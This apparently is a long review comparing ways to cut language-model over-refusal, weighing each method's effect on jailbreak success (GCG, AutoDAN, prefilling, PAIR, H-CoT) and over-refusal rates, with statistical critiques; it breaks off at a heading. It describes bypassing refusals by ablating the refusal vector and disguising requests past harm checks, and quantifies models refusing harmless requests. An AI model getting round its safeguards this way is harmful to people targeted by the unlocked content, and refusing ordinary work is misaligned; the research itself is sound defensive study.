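Alongside the FalseReject test set, Zhang, Xu and colleagues published about 15,000 training prompts, all harmless requests that sound dangerous. A language model answered each prompt in four steps. It pointed out that the request had a safe and an unsafe reading, helped in detail with the safe one, explained the risks of the unsafe one, and closed with a summary and a caution.

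The team fine-tuned pretrained models that had no safety tuning. They trained a baseline version of each model on 12,000 general examples from Tulu 3's training data, and a second version on such examples plus 1,300 from FalseReject. Between the baseline and the second version, the share of FalseReject test prompts that received a full or safe partial answer rose from 66% to 99% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 66% to 97% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 70% to 99% for Gemma 2 2B.

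The measure probably makes the new version look better than it is, because the training examples are close to a template for safe partial answers. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, Qwen improved less, from 53% to 77%. It didn't become less safe on plain harmful requests, and its safety score on SORRY-Bench rose from 92% to 95%.

The jailbreak tests used 200 requests from AdvBench. Each cell below gives the attack success rate (ASR) for the baseline, then for the version trained with FalseReject data.

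| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 51.5% → 45.5% | 46.5% → 46.0% | not reported |
| Prefilling | 33.5% → 27.5% | 40.0% → 31.5% | 49.0% → 48.5% |
| AutoDAN, basic search | 79.0% → 75.5% | 87.5% → 86.5% | 84.0% → 79.5% |
| AutoDAN, hierarchical search | 87.0% → 84.5% | 91.0% → 90.0% | 86.0% → 79.0% |

The attack success rate fell in all 11 comparisons. Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that their training doesn't make a model more vulnerable, and they credit the reasoned answers. But the paper doesn't state whether they ran the GCG and AutoDAN searches separately on each version. If they reused text built against the baseline, the tuned models faced only transferred attacks in those tests. This doubt doesn't apply to prefilling, which involves no search.

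The team also checked whether its training affected more than the opening of a reply. It measured how far fine-tuning had shifted each model's token probabilities at each position in 1,000 refusals. In Gemma and Llama, the shift stayed large well past the first five tokens, where it was much larger than in the companies' own chat versions. But prefilling still succeeded on 27.5% to 48.5% of requests to the tuned models, so the large shift did not make the refusals hard to bypass.

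### How large a loss the tests could have missed

With only 200 requests, these results can't rule out a moderate loss. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n separate requests, the 95% margin on the difference is:

margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

For GCG on Qwen, the margin of error is 9.8 percentage points, so the measured fall of 6 points is compatible with anything from a fall of about 16 points to a rise of about 4. On Llama 3.2 1B, the fall of half a point is compatible with a rise of about 9. None of the 11 falls exceeds its margin of error.

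The formula treats the two sets of requests as independent. If, for example, both versions were tested on the same 200 requests and the outcome changed on 40 of them, comparing the results request by request would reduce the margin of error to about 6 points. Readers can't do this calculation because the paper gives only totals. Reducing the unpaired margin to 5 points when the ASR is near 50% would have required about 770 requests, more than AdvBench contains.

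All 11 results are falls, which is some evidence that the training had an effect. If the results were independent and the training had no effect, the chance of 11 falls would be 1 in 2,048. But they come from only three pairs of models, and any accidental difference between the two training runs in a pair would affect every attack on that pair. If each pair counts as one observation, the chance of all three falling is 1 in 8.

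The baseline models also had little resistance to jailbreaks. AutoDAN already succeeded on 79% to 91% of requests, which left little room for its success rate to rise, and GCG succeeded on about half. Retraining a more resistant model may not give the same result.

Another problem with the comparison is that the new version received extra safety training. Each of the 1,300 added examples discusses a danger and what to avoid, and the baseline received nothing in their place. The small drops in ASR, if real, may come from this added material rather than from answering more harmless requests.

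### Look-alike prompts with direct answers

Xue and colleagues made training examples from what they call refusal triggers, the harmless cues left over from harmful training requests. They had GPT-4o write a harmless version of each request using the same cues, and they kept only the versions that GPT-4o would answer.

The team trained two versions of each model, keeping the harmful part of the weighted training loss the same and changing only the data for the harmless part. One version used Alpaca, a large collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and the other used the 248 examples built from the triggers.

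| Model and type of training | Harmless examples | JailbreakBench harmless prompts refused | OR-Bench hard prompts refused | SORRY-Bench ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, supervised | Alpaca | 96% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, supervised | Triggers | 56% | 59.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, supervised | Alpaca | 90% | 99.6% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, supervised | Triggers | 75% | 51.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, reinforcement learning | Alpaca | 67% | 98.5% | 8.2% |
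| Llama 3 8B, reinforcement learning | Triggers | 18% | 57.1% | 25.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, refusals after a compliant opening | Alpaca | 92% | 99.9% | 18.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, refusals after a compliant opening | Triggers | 39% | 55.3% | 25.1% |

In all four pairs, the version trained on triggers refused far fewer harmless prompts and had a higher ASR. Only the Llama 2 pair faced an attack (prefilling) instead of plain requests, and the same keyword list scores both sides of every comparison. (The paper also gives overall averages, but some of them don't follow from the individual rates.)

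The Llama 3 pair trained by reinforcement learning has the largest rise in ASR. Its refusals of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts fell from 67% to 18%, while its ASR on SORRY-Bench tripled from 8.2%. This was more than a change of threshold, because the separation d′, calculated roughly from these two sets, rose from about 0.95 to 1.58. At the higher d′, the model could have kept its ASR at 8.2% while refusing about 42% of the harmless prompts. So about half of the reduction in overrefusal came from better discrimination, and the rest came from a threshold shift that also led the model to answer more harmful requests. The estimate is crude because the two sets cover different topics and the rates come from keyword matching.

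The result under prefilling is less striking but more directly relevant to jailbreaks. On the 450 requests from SORRY-Bench, Llama 2's attack success rate was 6.9 points higher with the trigger examples. The unpaired margin of error is about 5.4 points, so the choice of requests is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The smaller increases on the other two sets of harmful requests are harder to distinguish from chance.

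However, the rise depends on the choice of baseline. Before any of this training, Llama 2 refused 56% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts, and prefilling succeeded on 47.6% of the SORRY-Bench requests. Training with triggers lowered both figures, to 39% and 25.1%. This is an improvement on both measures over the original Llama 2, but a trade-off compared with the Alpaca version. On OR-Bench's hard prompts, though, refusals rose from the original model's 5% to 55%. That 5% is hard to reconcile with the 96% that Cui and colleagues found for a larger Llama 2.

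Xue and colleagues also varied how closely the harmless examples resembled the harmful ones. With the original triggers as the harmless examples, Llama 3 refused 21% of ordinary user questions and had an attack success rate of 8.0% on SORRY-Bench. Those figures were 55% and 3.5% with triggers reworded to drop one element, and 60% and 4.2% with freely reworded triggers. The researchers see an inherent tension between safety and overrefusal in these results. But freely reworded triggers gave slightly worse results on both measures than triggers with one element dropped, which doesn't fit that pattern.

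*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* ran a cleaner comparison with harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. The researchers began with 5,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and sampled 64 responses to each from Llama 3 8B. Three classifiers voted on which responses were harmful. The researchers then collected the prompts that drew harmful responses only some of the time and paired each with a harmless response that the model had produced.

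They hardened the model on half of this pool, either the prompts that had worked most often or a random half. They then repeated the training with the same harmful prompts in the same order, but alternated them with an equal number of harmless prompts written in jailbreak style, each paired with a helpful answer. The table shows the results on separate WildJailbreak prompts. The d′ values are calculated from the published rates, with every failed attack counted as a refusal.

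| Version of Llama 3 8B | Disguised harmless prompts refused | ASR | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.4% | 11.5% | 1.96 |
| Hardest half | 83.8% | 2.1% | 1.05 |
| Hardest half plus harmless prompts | 49.0% | 5.1% | 1.66 |
| Random half | 78.6% | 3.1% | 1.07 |
| Random half plus harmless prompts | 30.0% | 7.9% | 1.94 |

Hardening alone made the model much worse at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, and it mostly learned to refuse anything written as a jailbreak. Adding the harmless prompts cut overrefusal by 35 to 49 points and raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 3 to 5 points. With the random half, d′, which measures how well the model tells the two kinds apart, returned to almost exactly its original value. The final model therefore distinguished the prompts about as well as the original Llama but refused somewhat more readily.

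On a second set of disguised prompts, WildGuardMix, however, the whole procedure made both successful attacks and refusals of harmless prompts more common. The model trained on the random half plus harmless prompts had an ASR of 4.4%, compared with 3.2% for the original Llama, and refused 40% of harmless prompts, compared with 20%. In a smaller Llama with 3 billion parameters, adding the harmless prompts raised the WildJailbreak ASR by 2 to 6 percentage points, and the model still refused more than 50% of disguised harmless prompts.

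The researchers tested these models on fixed prompts from the same collection as the training data, without searching for jailbreaks, and took only each model's most probable response. They could therefore have missed a larger difference.

They included a control that most studies lack, a version of the model trained only on ordinary harmless prompts with the model's own answers. Its attack success rate on ClearHarm, a set of openly harmful prompts, rose from 1.1% to 6.8%, and its refusals of disguised harmless WildJailbreak prompts rose from 22% to 32%. Further training can thus weaken refusals of harmful prompts even when it isn't aimed at overrefusal. Without such a control, a developer could blame refusal-reduction tuning for a loss that almost any fine-tuning would have caused.

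### Changing only the wording of refusals

A developer can also reduce overrefusal without adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data. Kim and Kim dropped the stock apology from their 256 safety examples, which they mixed with 1,024 ordinary instructions. XSTest compliance rose from 39% to 71% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 49% to 75% for Mistral 7B, from 44% to 68% for Gemma 2 9B and from 37% to 65% for Qwen2.5-7B. The same pattern appeared in models from 2 to 72 billion parameters.

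The apology seems to matter mainly because it is always the same. When the researchers replaced it with 15 differently worded refusals, Llama complied with 55% of the XSTest prompts. When they removed it and began every explanation with "Thank you for asking!", Llama complied with only 44%, even though that phrase is not a refusal. A fixed opening apparently makes it easy for a model to link superficial features of a request to a type of response.

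The table shows harmful compliance on the four benchmarks that Kim and Kim describe as jailbreak-style, with the apology and then without it.

| Model | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | WildJailbreak | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% → 25% | 11% → 8% | 19% → 17% | 27% → 29% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% → 20% | 6% → 5% | 16% → 16% | 20% → 19% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18% → 19% | 4% → 4% | 14% → 10% | 19% → 19% |
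| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% → 19% | 5% → 5% | 19% → 15% | 20% → 19% |

Harmful compliance fell in eight of the 16 comparisons, stayed the same in six and rose in two, by at most two points. These results are better than those with the trigger examples, and the gain in helpfulness was large. But Kim and Kim report no attack optimized against the tuned models, and most of the evidence about disguised requests comes from WildJailbreak.

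The paper's own measurement of the entropy of the response's first token suggests where a hidden weakness could be. This entropy is close to zero when the model almost always begins the same way. On AdvBench requests, Llama's entropy was 0.04 with the apology and 1.11 without it, the equivalent of choosing among about three equally likely tokens. The tests used only the most probable response, which was rarely harmful. An attacker who samples a hundred responses will also see less probable openings, and nobody has checked how many of those lead to harmful answers. It might also be easier to promote a compliant opening with GCG when no single refusal dominates.

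Llama overrefused least when the explanation named the requested action instead of referring to "such a request", which raised its XSTest compliance further, to 80%. This version complied with 4% of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench and 5% of those in MaliciousInstruct, but the published jailbreak-style results don't include it.

### Training models to reason about safety

Zhang, Xu and colleagues made a second set of FalseReject examples that include reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, so that developers can train a model's reasoning as well as its answers. A version of Llama 3 8B trained only on general reasoning problems declined or safely answered 17% of AdvBench requests. Adding 1,300 of the new examples to the training data raised this to 100%, and the model still gave useful answers to all the hard OR-Bench prompts.

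None of the added prompts was harmful, so the model must have learned to decline from the passages that explain what an unsafe reading of a prompt would involve. This supports the suspicion that FalseReject works partly as ordinary safety training. The jailbreak results cover only the non-reasoning models, so they don't show whether the reasoning versions resist attacks equally well.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, trained models to judge whether answers were safe instead of imitating safe ones. They sampled eight answers to each prompt from the model itself and, for each harmful prompt, kept one safe and one unsafe answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote a critique of each selected answer and a verdict of safe or unsafe. The model was trained to produce the critique and verdict on about 6,000 such examples,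 none of which trained it to refuse.

The table compares this with STAR-1, a method that trains on expert answers with reasoning about safety rules. The starting models are versions of Qwen that DeepSeek trained to reason. H-CoT is an attack that gives the model reasoning that favours compliance.

| Model and training | XSTest compliance | FORTRESS ASR | WildJailbreak ASR | H-CoT ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
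| 7B, original | 90.8% | 39.0% | 56.0% | 100% |
| 7B, STAR-1 | 77.2% | 33.2% | 30.0% | 98% |
| 7B, judging answers | 89.6% | 22.6% | 21.6% | 92% |
| 14B, original | 95.6% | 52.6% | 44.4% | 100% |
| 14B, STAR-1 | 94.0% | 28.2% | 18.4% | 100% |
| 14B, judging answers | 98.0% | 19.2% | 6.8% | 90% |

Models trained to judge answers refused fewer harmless questions than those trained with STAR-1 and were harder to jailbreak on all three tests. Much of the jailbreak resistance appears to come from the explanation in the critique. Training the 14-billion-parameter model on verdicts alone raised the attack success rate on FORTRESS from 19.2% to 46.8%.

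They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded safe answers to harmful prompts and safe, non-refusing answers to harmless ones. The 14-billion-parameter model's attack success rate on FORTRESS fell to 5.2%, and its compliance rate on XSTest rose to 99.2%, but the H-CoT attack still succeeded 62% of the time.

The study tested only fixed attack prompts from benchmarks. FORTRESS is a better test than WildJailbreak, which also supplied some of the training prompts. XSTest is easy for current models, and the models answered more than 90% of its prompts even before retraining. The study therefore shows mainly that weakly protected models can gain jailbreak resistance with little added overrefusal.

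Training can also make a model explore harmful interpretations in its reasoning. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that a model can't resolve an ambiguous request if it never considers the harmful interpretation while reasoning. On harmful prompts, they gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a capped reward for harmful reasoning and a separate reward for a safe final answer. On harmless prompts, they rewarded helpfulness.

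The rewards worked only when each applied to its own part of the response. The reasoning then became moderately more harmful while the answers remained safe. When the researchers instead applied the sum of the rewards to the whole response, the reasoning grew steadily more harmful and answers to ordinary prompts became less helpful. When they also skipped responses whose answers were already fully safe, the reasoning became less harmful, the opposite of what they intended.

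They attacked the model with PAIR and GCG on HarmBench requests, and measured compliance with harmless prompts from XSTest, FORTRESS and FalseReject. They combine the two results as:

score = √[(D² + C²) / 2]

D is the share of attacks that the model withstood and C is its compliance rate. The new model scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for a version rewarded only for its final answers. However, the formula is a poor guide to a trade-off because it does little to penalise imbalance between the two measures. A model with 0.93 on both gets the same score as one with 0.99 on one and about 0.87 on the other.

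The prefilling test is easier to interpret. A model with its refusals removed wrote harmful opening sentences for the reasoning, and the tested model continued them. On ClearHarm, the final answers had an average safety score of 0.90 (out of 1) with the new training and 0.87 when only final answers were rewarded. On the harmful FORTRESS prompts, the scores were 0.82 and 0.77. The gains are modest, but they suggest a model can learn to recover from harmful reasoning.

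These tests score only the final answer, so they miss harmful content in the reasoning. In one published example, the model reasons through the steps of a blackmail scheme before refusing. A company can hide the reasoning from users of a hosted model, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read it. For open-weight models, this training may partly move harmful content from the answer to the reasoning.

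### Why the results differ

Whether ASR rose or fell depended partly on the baseline. Xue and colleagues started from Alpaca-trained models that refused almost every hard OR-Bench prompt and often had an ASR near zero, so removing that general caution was likely to raise ASR. The FalseReject baselines were already so vulnerable to AutoDAN that their ASR could hardly rise, and the original reasoning models in the study by Zhang, Chen and colleagues had little protection to lose.

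Baseline refusal rates can't fully explain the difference, because Kim and Kim also started from models that refused most XSTest prompts and found no comparable rise. The answers used in training probably matter too. Training on the trigger examples and the disguised harmless prompts teaches a model to help directly when a prompt has features that harmful requests share. In the threshold model, this can lower the harm scores of both harmless and harmful requests. FalseReject's answers also help, but they name the dangerous reading of the prompt and steer away from it. Removing the apology doesn't change the harmful requests in the training data or the reasons for refusing them.

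This explanation is plausible but untested. The teams used different models, amounts of data and judges, and none trained a model on the same look-alike prompts once with direct answers and once with reasoned ones. Xue and colleagues changed both the number of harmless examples and their content, so the effect of content alone is uncertain even in their study.

The experiments also differ in the strength of their attacks, and these differences don't support reassuring conclusions. ASR rose under plain requests, fixed prompts and prefilling, which are tests that take little effort. A search aimed at the tuned model could well have produced larger rises. The clearest report of no loss under a search attack comes from the FalseReject models, but their baselines were weak and their results do not rule out a rise of several points.

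The hardened Llama 3 8B in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* is probably the most relevant case for a developer whose chat model is already robust, because it began as a finished chat model and both versions were trained on the same harmful prompts. However, the researchers added the harmless examples during the hardening, not after it.

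## Experiments that change activations or weights directly

Retraining a model to refuse less can also have unintended effects. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, training only on ordinary harmless prompts weakened refusals of harmful ones. Instead of ordinary retraining, several teams edit a finished model's activations, weights or next-word probabilities.

The edited model is otherwise identical to the original, so any change in attack success must come from the edit. The developer can vary the strength of the edit with a single number and measure how overrefusal and attack success change. However, a direction in the activations can carry information besides refusal, so the edit may change other behavior too.

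### Removing a false-refusal vector

The refusal direction drives refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues, in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, tried to remove only the part that causes overrefusal:

1. Record the model's average activations on 128 harmful prompts, 128 ordinary harmless prompts and 128 pseudo-harmful prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset.
2. Subtract the ordinary average from the harmful average to get the true refusal vector, r. Subtract it from the pseudo-harmful average to get the false refusal vector, w.
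3. Take out the part of w that points along r.
4. Remove what is left of w from the activations at every layer and token, which the developer can do permanently by editing the weights.

With r scaled to length 1, step 3 is:

w′ = w − λ r(r · w)

At λ = 1, w′ has no overlap with r. The results for Llama 2 7B show why this step matters.

| Vector removed | Harmful requests answered | OR-Bench hard prompts answered |
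|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% |
| True refusal vector | 93.0% | 100% |
| False refusal vector, unadjusted | 46.1% | 100% |
| False refusal vector, overlap taken out | 3.1% | 65.6% |

Without step 3, an edit aimed at overrefusal would have removed almost half of the refusals that the developer wanted to keep. With step 3, compliance on the hard prompts rose by 51 points, and the model still refused almost as many plain harmful requests as before. In four other models, compliance on the hard prompts rose by 13 to 26 points. On JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, three of the five models each answered two more than before, and the other two answered the same number.

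Lowering λ makes the model more permissive. At λ = 1, Llama 2 7B refuses to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking. At 0.8 it answers but warns that this can harm the fish's health, and at 0.6 it gives full instructions. But at 0.6 it also helps write a browser extension that charges shoppers different prices according to ethnicity, a request it refuses at 0.8. In Llama 2 13B, compliance with harmful requests stays low as λ falls, so the size of the trade-off depends on how far apart the two vectors are.

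The harmful requests in these tests contained no jailbreaks, so the tests don't measure whether the edited models are easier to jailbreak. The edits may make refusal depend more on the true refusal vector, which would help an attack that suppresses it. An attacker who has the weights doesn't need a jailbreak, because removing that vector makes the model answer 93% of harmful requests.

### Steering that depends on the request

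*SCANS* (Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2024) weakens refusal for requests that seem harmless and strengthens it for those that seem harmful, whereas removing a vector applies the same change to every request. It calculates a refusal vector from 64 harmful and 64 harmless questions and applies it only in the middle layers, where the vector makes words such as "cannot" more probable.

To choose the direction of steering, they add a compliant word such as "Sure" after the request and measure how the activations change. They compare this change with the average change for known harmful questions, then adjust the activations x:

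x′ = x + σαv

Here v is the refusal vector and α is the steering strength. The sign σ is +1 if the two changes are similar enough and −1 otherwise.

Self-CD, by Shi and colleagues, is a form of contrastive decoding that changes the next-word probabilities instead. The model processes each request twice, with and without a system prompt about safety. The method then lowers the probability of words that the safety prompt made more likely, such as the opening of a refusal. It needs no training, but it slows the model down.

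Cao and colleagues tested both methods, using their own reproduction of Self-CD. The table shows refusal rates.

| Model and method | XSTest safe prompts | XSTest unsafe prompts | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 58.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B, Self-CD | 14.8% | 97.5% | 98.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, SCANS | 9.2% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Vicuna 7B, original | 20.8% | 88.0% | 76.0% |
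| Vicuna 7B, Self-CD | 10.0% | 83.0% | 56.0% |
| Vicuna 7B, SCANS | 5.6% | 87.0% | 98.0% |

On Vicuna, Self-CD reduced refusals in every column of the results, which looks like a change in the threshold for refusing. SCANS cut refusals of safe prompts but raised refusals of MaliciousInstruct's harmful questions by 22 points, so a lower overall tendency to refuse can't explain its effect. It was less successful on Llama 2, which answered 13 of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts after steering and none before. SCANS also did well on AdvBench, but this is weaker evidence because the 64 harmful questions used to build its steering came from AdvBench too.

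These comparisons again use plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks or attacks adapted to the edit. An attacker's obvious target in SCANS is its check for whether a request is harmful. If a disguised harmful request passes as harmless, SCANS subtracts the refusal vector, which makes the model less likely to refuse than it was before the edit. Self-CD has no such check, but it makes refusal words less likely for harmful requests too.

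### Tying the answer to the judgement of harm

In *LLM-VA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) build a similar dependence on the request into the weights. At each layer, they fit one linear classifier to separate requests the model answers from those it refuses, and another to separate harmless requests from harmful ones. These classifiers give an answer vector, a, and a benign vector, b. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular in all 12 models they studied.

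The team's result fits the separate harm and refusal signals that Zhao and colleagues found. But the team's conclusion that models decide whether to answer independently of whether a request is safe is too strong. Signals along perpendicular directions can still be correlated, and safety-tuned models refuse harmful requests more often than safe ones.

The edit makes the first signal follow the second. If x is the input to a layer's output matrix W, the researchers look for a change Δ such that, for every x:

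x(W + Δ)a = (sₐ/s_b) xWb

The numbers sₐ and s_b are the standard deviations of the activations along each vector, and their ratio puts the two signals on the same scale. The smallest change that works is:

Δ = [(sₐ/s_b)Wb − Wa]aᵀ

After this edit, the layer pushes the model towards answering only to the extent that it represents the request as harmless. Because changing one layer alters the input to later ones, the team recomputes the vectors and repeats the edit for up to 30 rounds. They keep the version that performs best on separate prompts.

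The 12 models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, three Phi models and six Qwen models. On average, ASR fell by 18.5% and overrefusal by 22.0%. The paper doesn't specify whether these are percentage points, but percentage points fit the rise in its combined score much better. The edit mostly lowered whichever rate was higher in each model. Mistral, which began with an ASR of 81% and overrefusal of 29%, changed mainly in ASR. Llama 3.1, which began at 7% and 53%, changed mainly in overrefusal.

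These tests used only about 50 prompts from each of four sets. The researchers had selected prompts that the original models handled wrongly, which favours almost any edited version. Results on sets that played no part in the edit were much less consistent:

| Model | AdvBench requests answered | OR-Bench harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6% → 7.7% | 48.2% → 46.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.4% → 27.3% | 7.3% → 37.3% |
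| Phi-4 4B | 0.6% → 0.6% | 58.8% → 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.4% → 3.7% | 24.6% → 19.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.2% → 4.8% | 40.3% → 51.9% |

Nine of the 12 models answered more AdvBench requests after the edit, and only Mistral answered fewer. Phi-4 4B had the best result. Its overrefusal fell by two thirds with no change on AdvBench, although the share of OR-Bench's toxic prompts it answered rose from 2.1% to 7.6%.

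The attack prompts came from a fixed collection, S-Eval, and nobody searched for new prompts to use against the edited models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who manipulates the harm signal could get past the edit. This risk is realistic because Chua and colleagues found that two existing attacks, PAIR and CodeAttack, suppress the signal in Llama 3.1.

### When overrefused prompts resemble malicious ones

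LLM-VA works only if the model can recognise that an overrefused prompt is harmless. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, doubt that it can. They trained classifiers on the activations for 100 malicious prompts and 100 ordinary harmless ones. The classifiers separated these two kinds well, but they labelled most of 100 overrefused prompts from OR-Bench as malicious. The result was the same with 1,000 prompts of each kind.

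The overlap may come partly from the choice of training prompts. The ordinary prompts rarely concern sensitive subjects, so a classifier could learn to detect sensitive subjects rather than harm. LLM-VA included prompts designed to provoke refusals among its harmless examples, and its classifiers separated harmless from harmful prompts cleanly. The activations may therefore contain the information needed to tell the two apart, even though a classifier trained on easier examples misses it.

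The team's remedy is a modified version of circuit breakers. It involves some retraining, but only of a small set of added weights. The researchers made two changes:

- Harmful examples count for less in training if their activations resemble the average for overrefused prompts. This protects similar harmless prompts.
- The refusals that the model must preserve come after a short harmful opening, so the model has more context before it refuses.

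In the next table, the ASR combines nine tests, with half the score coming from tests that need access to the model's weights and half from tests that don't. Overrefusal is the average across PHTest, OR-Bench's hard subset and FalseReject.

| Model and version | ASR | Overrefusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 13.7% | 40.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 7.5% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, new method | 8.6% | 25.4% |
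| Mistral 7B, original | 46.1% | 13.5% |
| Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | 9.3% | 37.5% |
| Mistral 7B, new method | 12.2% | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 18.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, circuit breakers | 16.9% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, new method | 17.1% | 14.8% |

The modified Llama 3 resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless prompts than the original. Compared with circuit breakers, its protection was about one point lower and its refusal rate on harmless prompts was 20 points lower. Qwen barely changed under either method.

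The tests covered a much wider range of attacks than the other editing experiments, including GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, CodeAttack, persona templates and requests in encoded text. On Llama 3, GCG succeeded on 6.9% of requests with the new method and 4.1% with circuit breakers. The corresponding rates for CodeAttack were 26% and 32%. It's unclear from the description of the tests whether the team ran the GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR searches separately on each version, so these attacks may not have been adapted to the version they were tested on.

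Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of reducing overrefusal. The team hardened each model with and without the two changes, then tested both versions on HarmBench and on WildGuardTest, which includes disguised requests. The separation d′ is calculated from the averages of the published rates.

| Hardened model | HarmBench ASR | WildGuardTest ASR | Overrefusal | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
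| Llama 3 8B, without the changes | 11.7% | 6.4% | 46.6% | 1.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, with them | 11.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% | 1.9 |
| Mistral 7B, without the changes | 11.3% | 4.2% | 36.5% | 1.8 |
| Mistral 7B, with them | 22.7% | 13.7% | 21.0% | 1.7 |

Llama 3 became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so it lost little robustness. Mistral's d′ hardly changed, so its lower overrefusal came almost entirely from a higher threshold. Its ASR at least doubled on both sets. The same method can therefore produce either of the threshold model's outcomes, depending on the language model.

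### How a combined score can hide the loss

Zhang, Chen and colleagues rank methods by a trade-off score that averages ASR and overrefusal, where lower is better. The changes lowered Mistral's score from 25.0 to 19.9. Both scores average five test results, three of which measure overrefusal, so overrefusal gets 60% of the weight.

The team recommends giving safety at least 70% of the weight in high-risk uses such as healthcare. When attack success rate (ASR) gets 70% of the weight, Mistral's score worsens from 16.4 to 19.0. Whether the changes helped therefore depends on the weight the developer gives safety, which the published score does not show.

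Zhang, Wang and colleagues use F1, in which higher scores are better:

F1 = 2A / (2A + B + C)

A is the number of harmless prompts answered, B the number of harmful prompts answered and C the number of harmless prompts refused. The published rates for Llama 3.1 8B on the unseen sets imply these counts:

| Version | Harmless answered (A) | Harmful answered (B) | Harmless refused (C) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
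| Original | 834 | 23 | 666 | 0.708 |
| Edited | 870 | 85 | 630 | 0.709 |

The edited model answers 36 more harmless prompts and 62 more harmful ones. Its F1 score rises slightly, even though harmful compliance nearly quadruples, because each extra harmless answer raises the numerator of F1, while each extra harmful answer only makes the denominator a little larger. A reader who saw only F1 would miss the increase in harmful compliance.

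### Steering models trained in different ways

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, measured ASR and overrefusal separately at several strengths of the same edit. They first trained three pretrained models to refuse in three ways: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with added written reasoning about why each request was safe or harmful, and ORPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Each cell gives the ASR on 2,000 disguised WildJailbreak prompts, then the share of harmless XSTest prompts refused.

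| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
| Supervised | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
| With reasoning | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

In all three models, ORPO produced a lower ASR and less overrefusal than supervised training. Differences in training data may explain some of this, because ORPO needs paired answers and the team trained it on a different mix of prompts. The trade-off between ORPO and training with reasoning was sharper in Gemma. Training with reasoning almost eliminated overrefusal there but left an ASR of 39%.

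The researchers swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts, one component at a time, to find out which parts of each network produce refusal. After supervised training, a single attention head had the largest effect in Llama, while many components in Gemma had similar effects. Training with reasoning shifted the main effects in both models to the MLPs.

The team then steered two models away from refusal by subtracting the refusal direction at several layers. They measured ASR on 250 WildJailbreak prompts.

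| Strength | Gemma (ORPO): overrefusal | Gemma (ORPO): ASR | Qwen (supervised): overrefusal | Qwen (supervised): ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.6% | 3.2% | 63.6% | 31.2% |
| 5 | 28.8% | 3.6% | 58.0% | 32.8% |
| 10 | 24.8% | 4.0% | 54.4% | 33.2% |
| 15 | 21.6% | 5.2% | 49.2% | 35.2% |
| 20 | 20.4% | 4.0% | 44.0% | 39.6% |

Steering reduced Gemma's overrefusal by 11 points and raised its ASR by less than one point (two prompts). It reduced Qwen's overrefusal by 20 points, but Qwen's ASR rose steadily, by more than eight points. Both models still did better than if steering had only changed their threshold, which would have moved them along their original curves to an ASR of about 7% in Gemma and 50% in Qwen. Some of that advantage may be an artefact of detecting overrefusal by keyword, since steering could remove the stock phrases without making the responses more helpful.

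Steering had unwanted effects in some models. In Llama after supervised training, steering towards refusal reduced the score on general knowledge questions from 35.5% to zero, so the direction in that model affects much more than refusal. Steering a single attention head in Gemma was meant to reduce overrefusal but slightly increased it. In Llama, the code for that single-head method made the model repeat the question even at zero steering strength. Researchers therefore need to compare an edited model with a zero-strength version as well as with the original.

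The team ran each steering test once, using fixed attack prompts rather than new attacks built against the steered models. When they ran the same Gemma model twice without changing anything, 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance. Gemma's two extra successful attacks are therefore well within run-to-run variation. Qwen's 21 are harder to attribute to chance, particularly as its attack success rate rose at every step.

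## Reports from deployed systems

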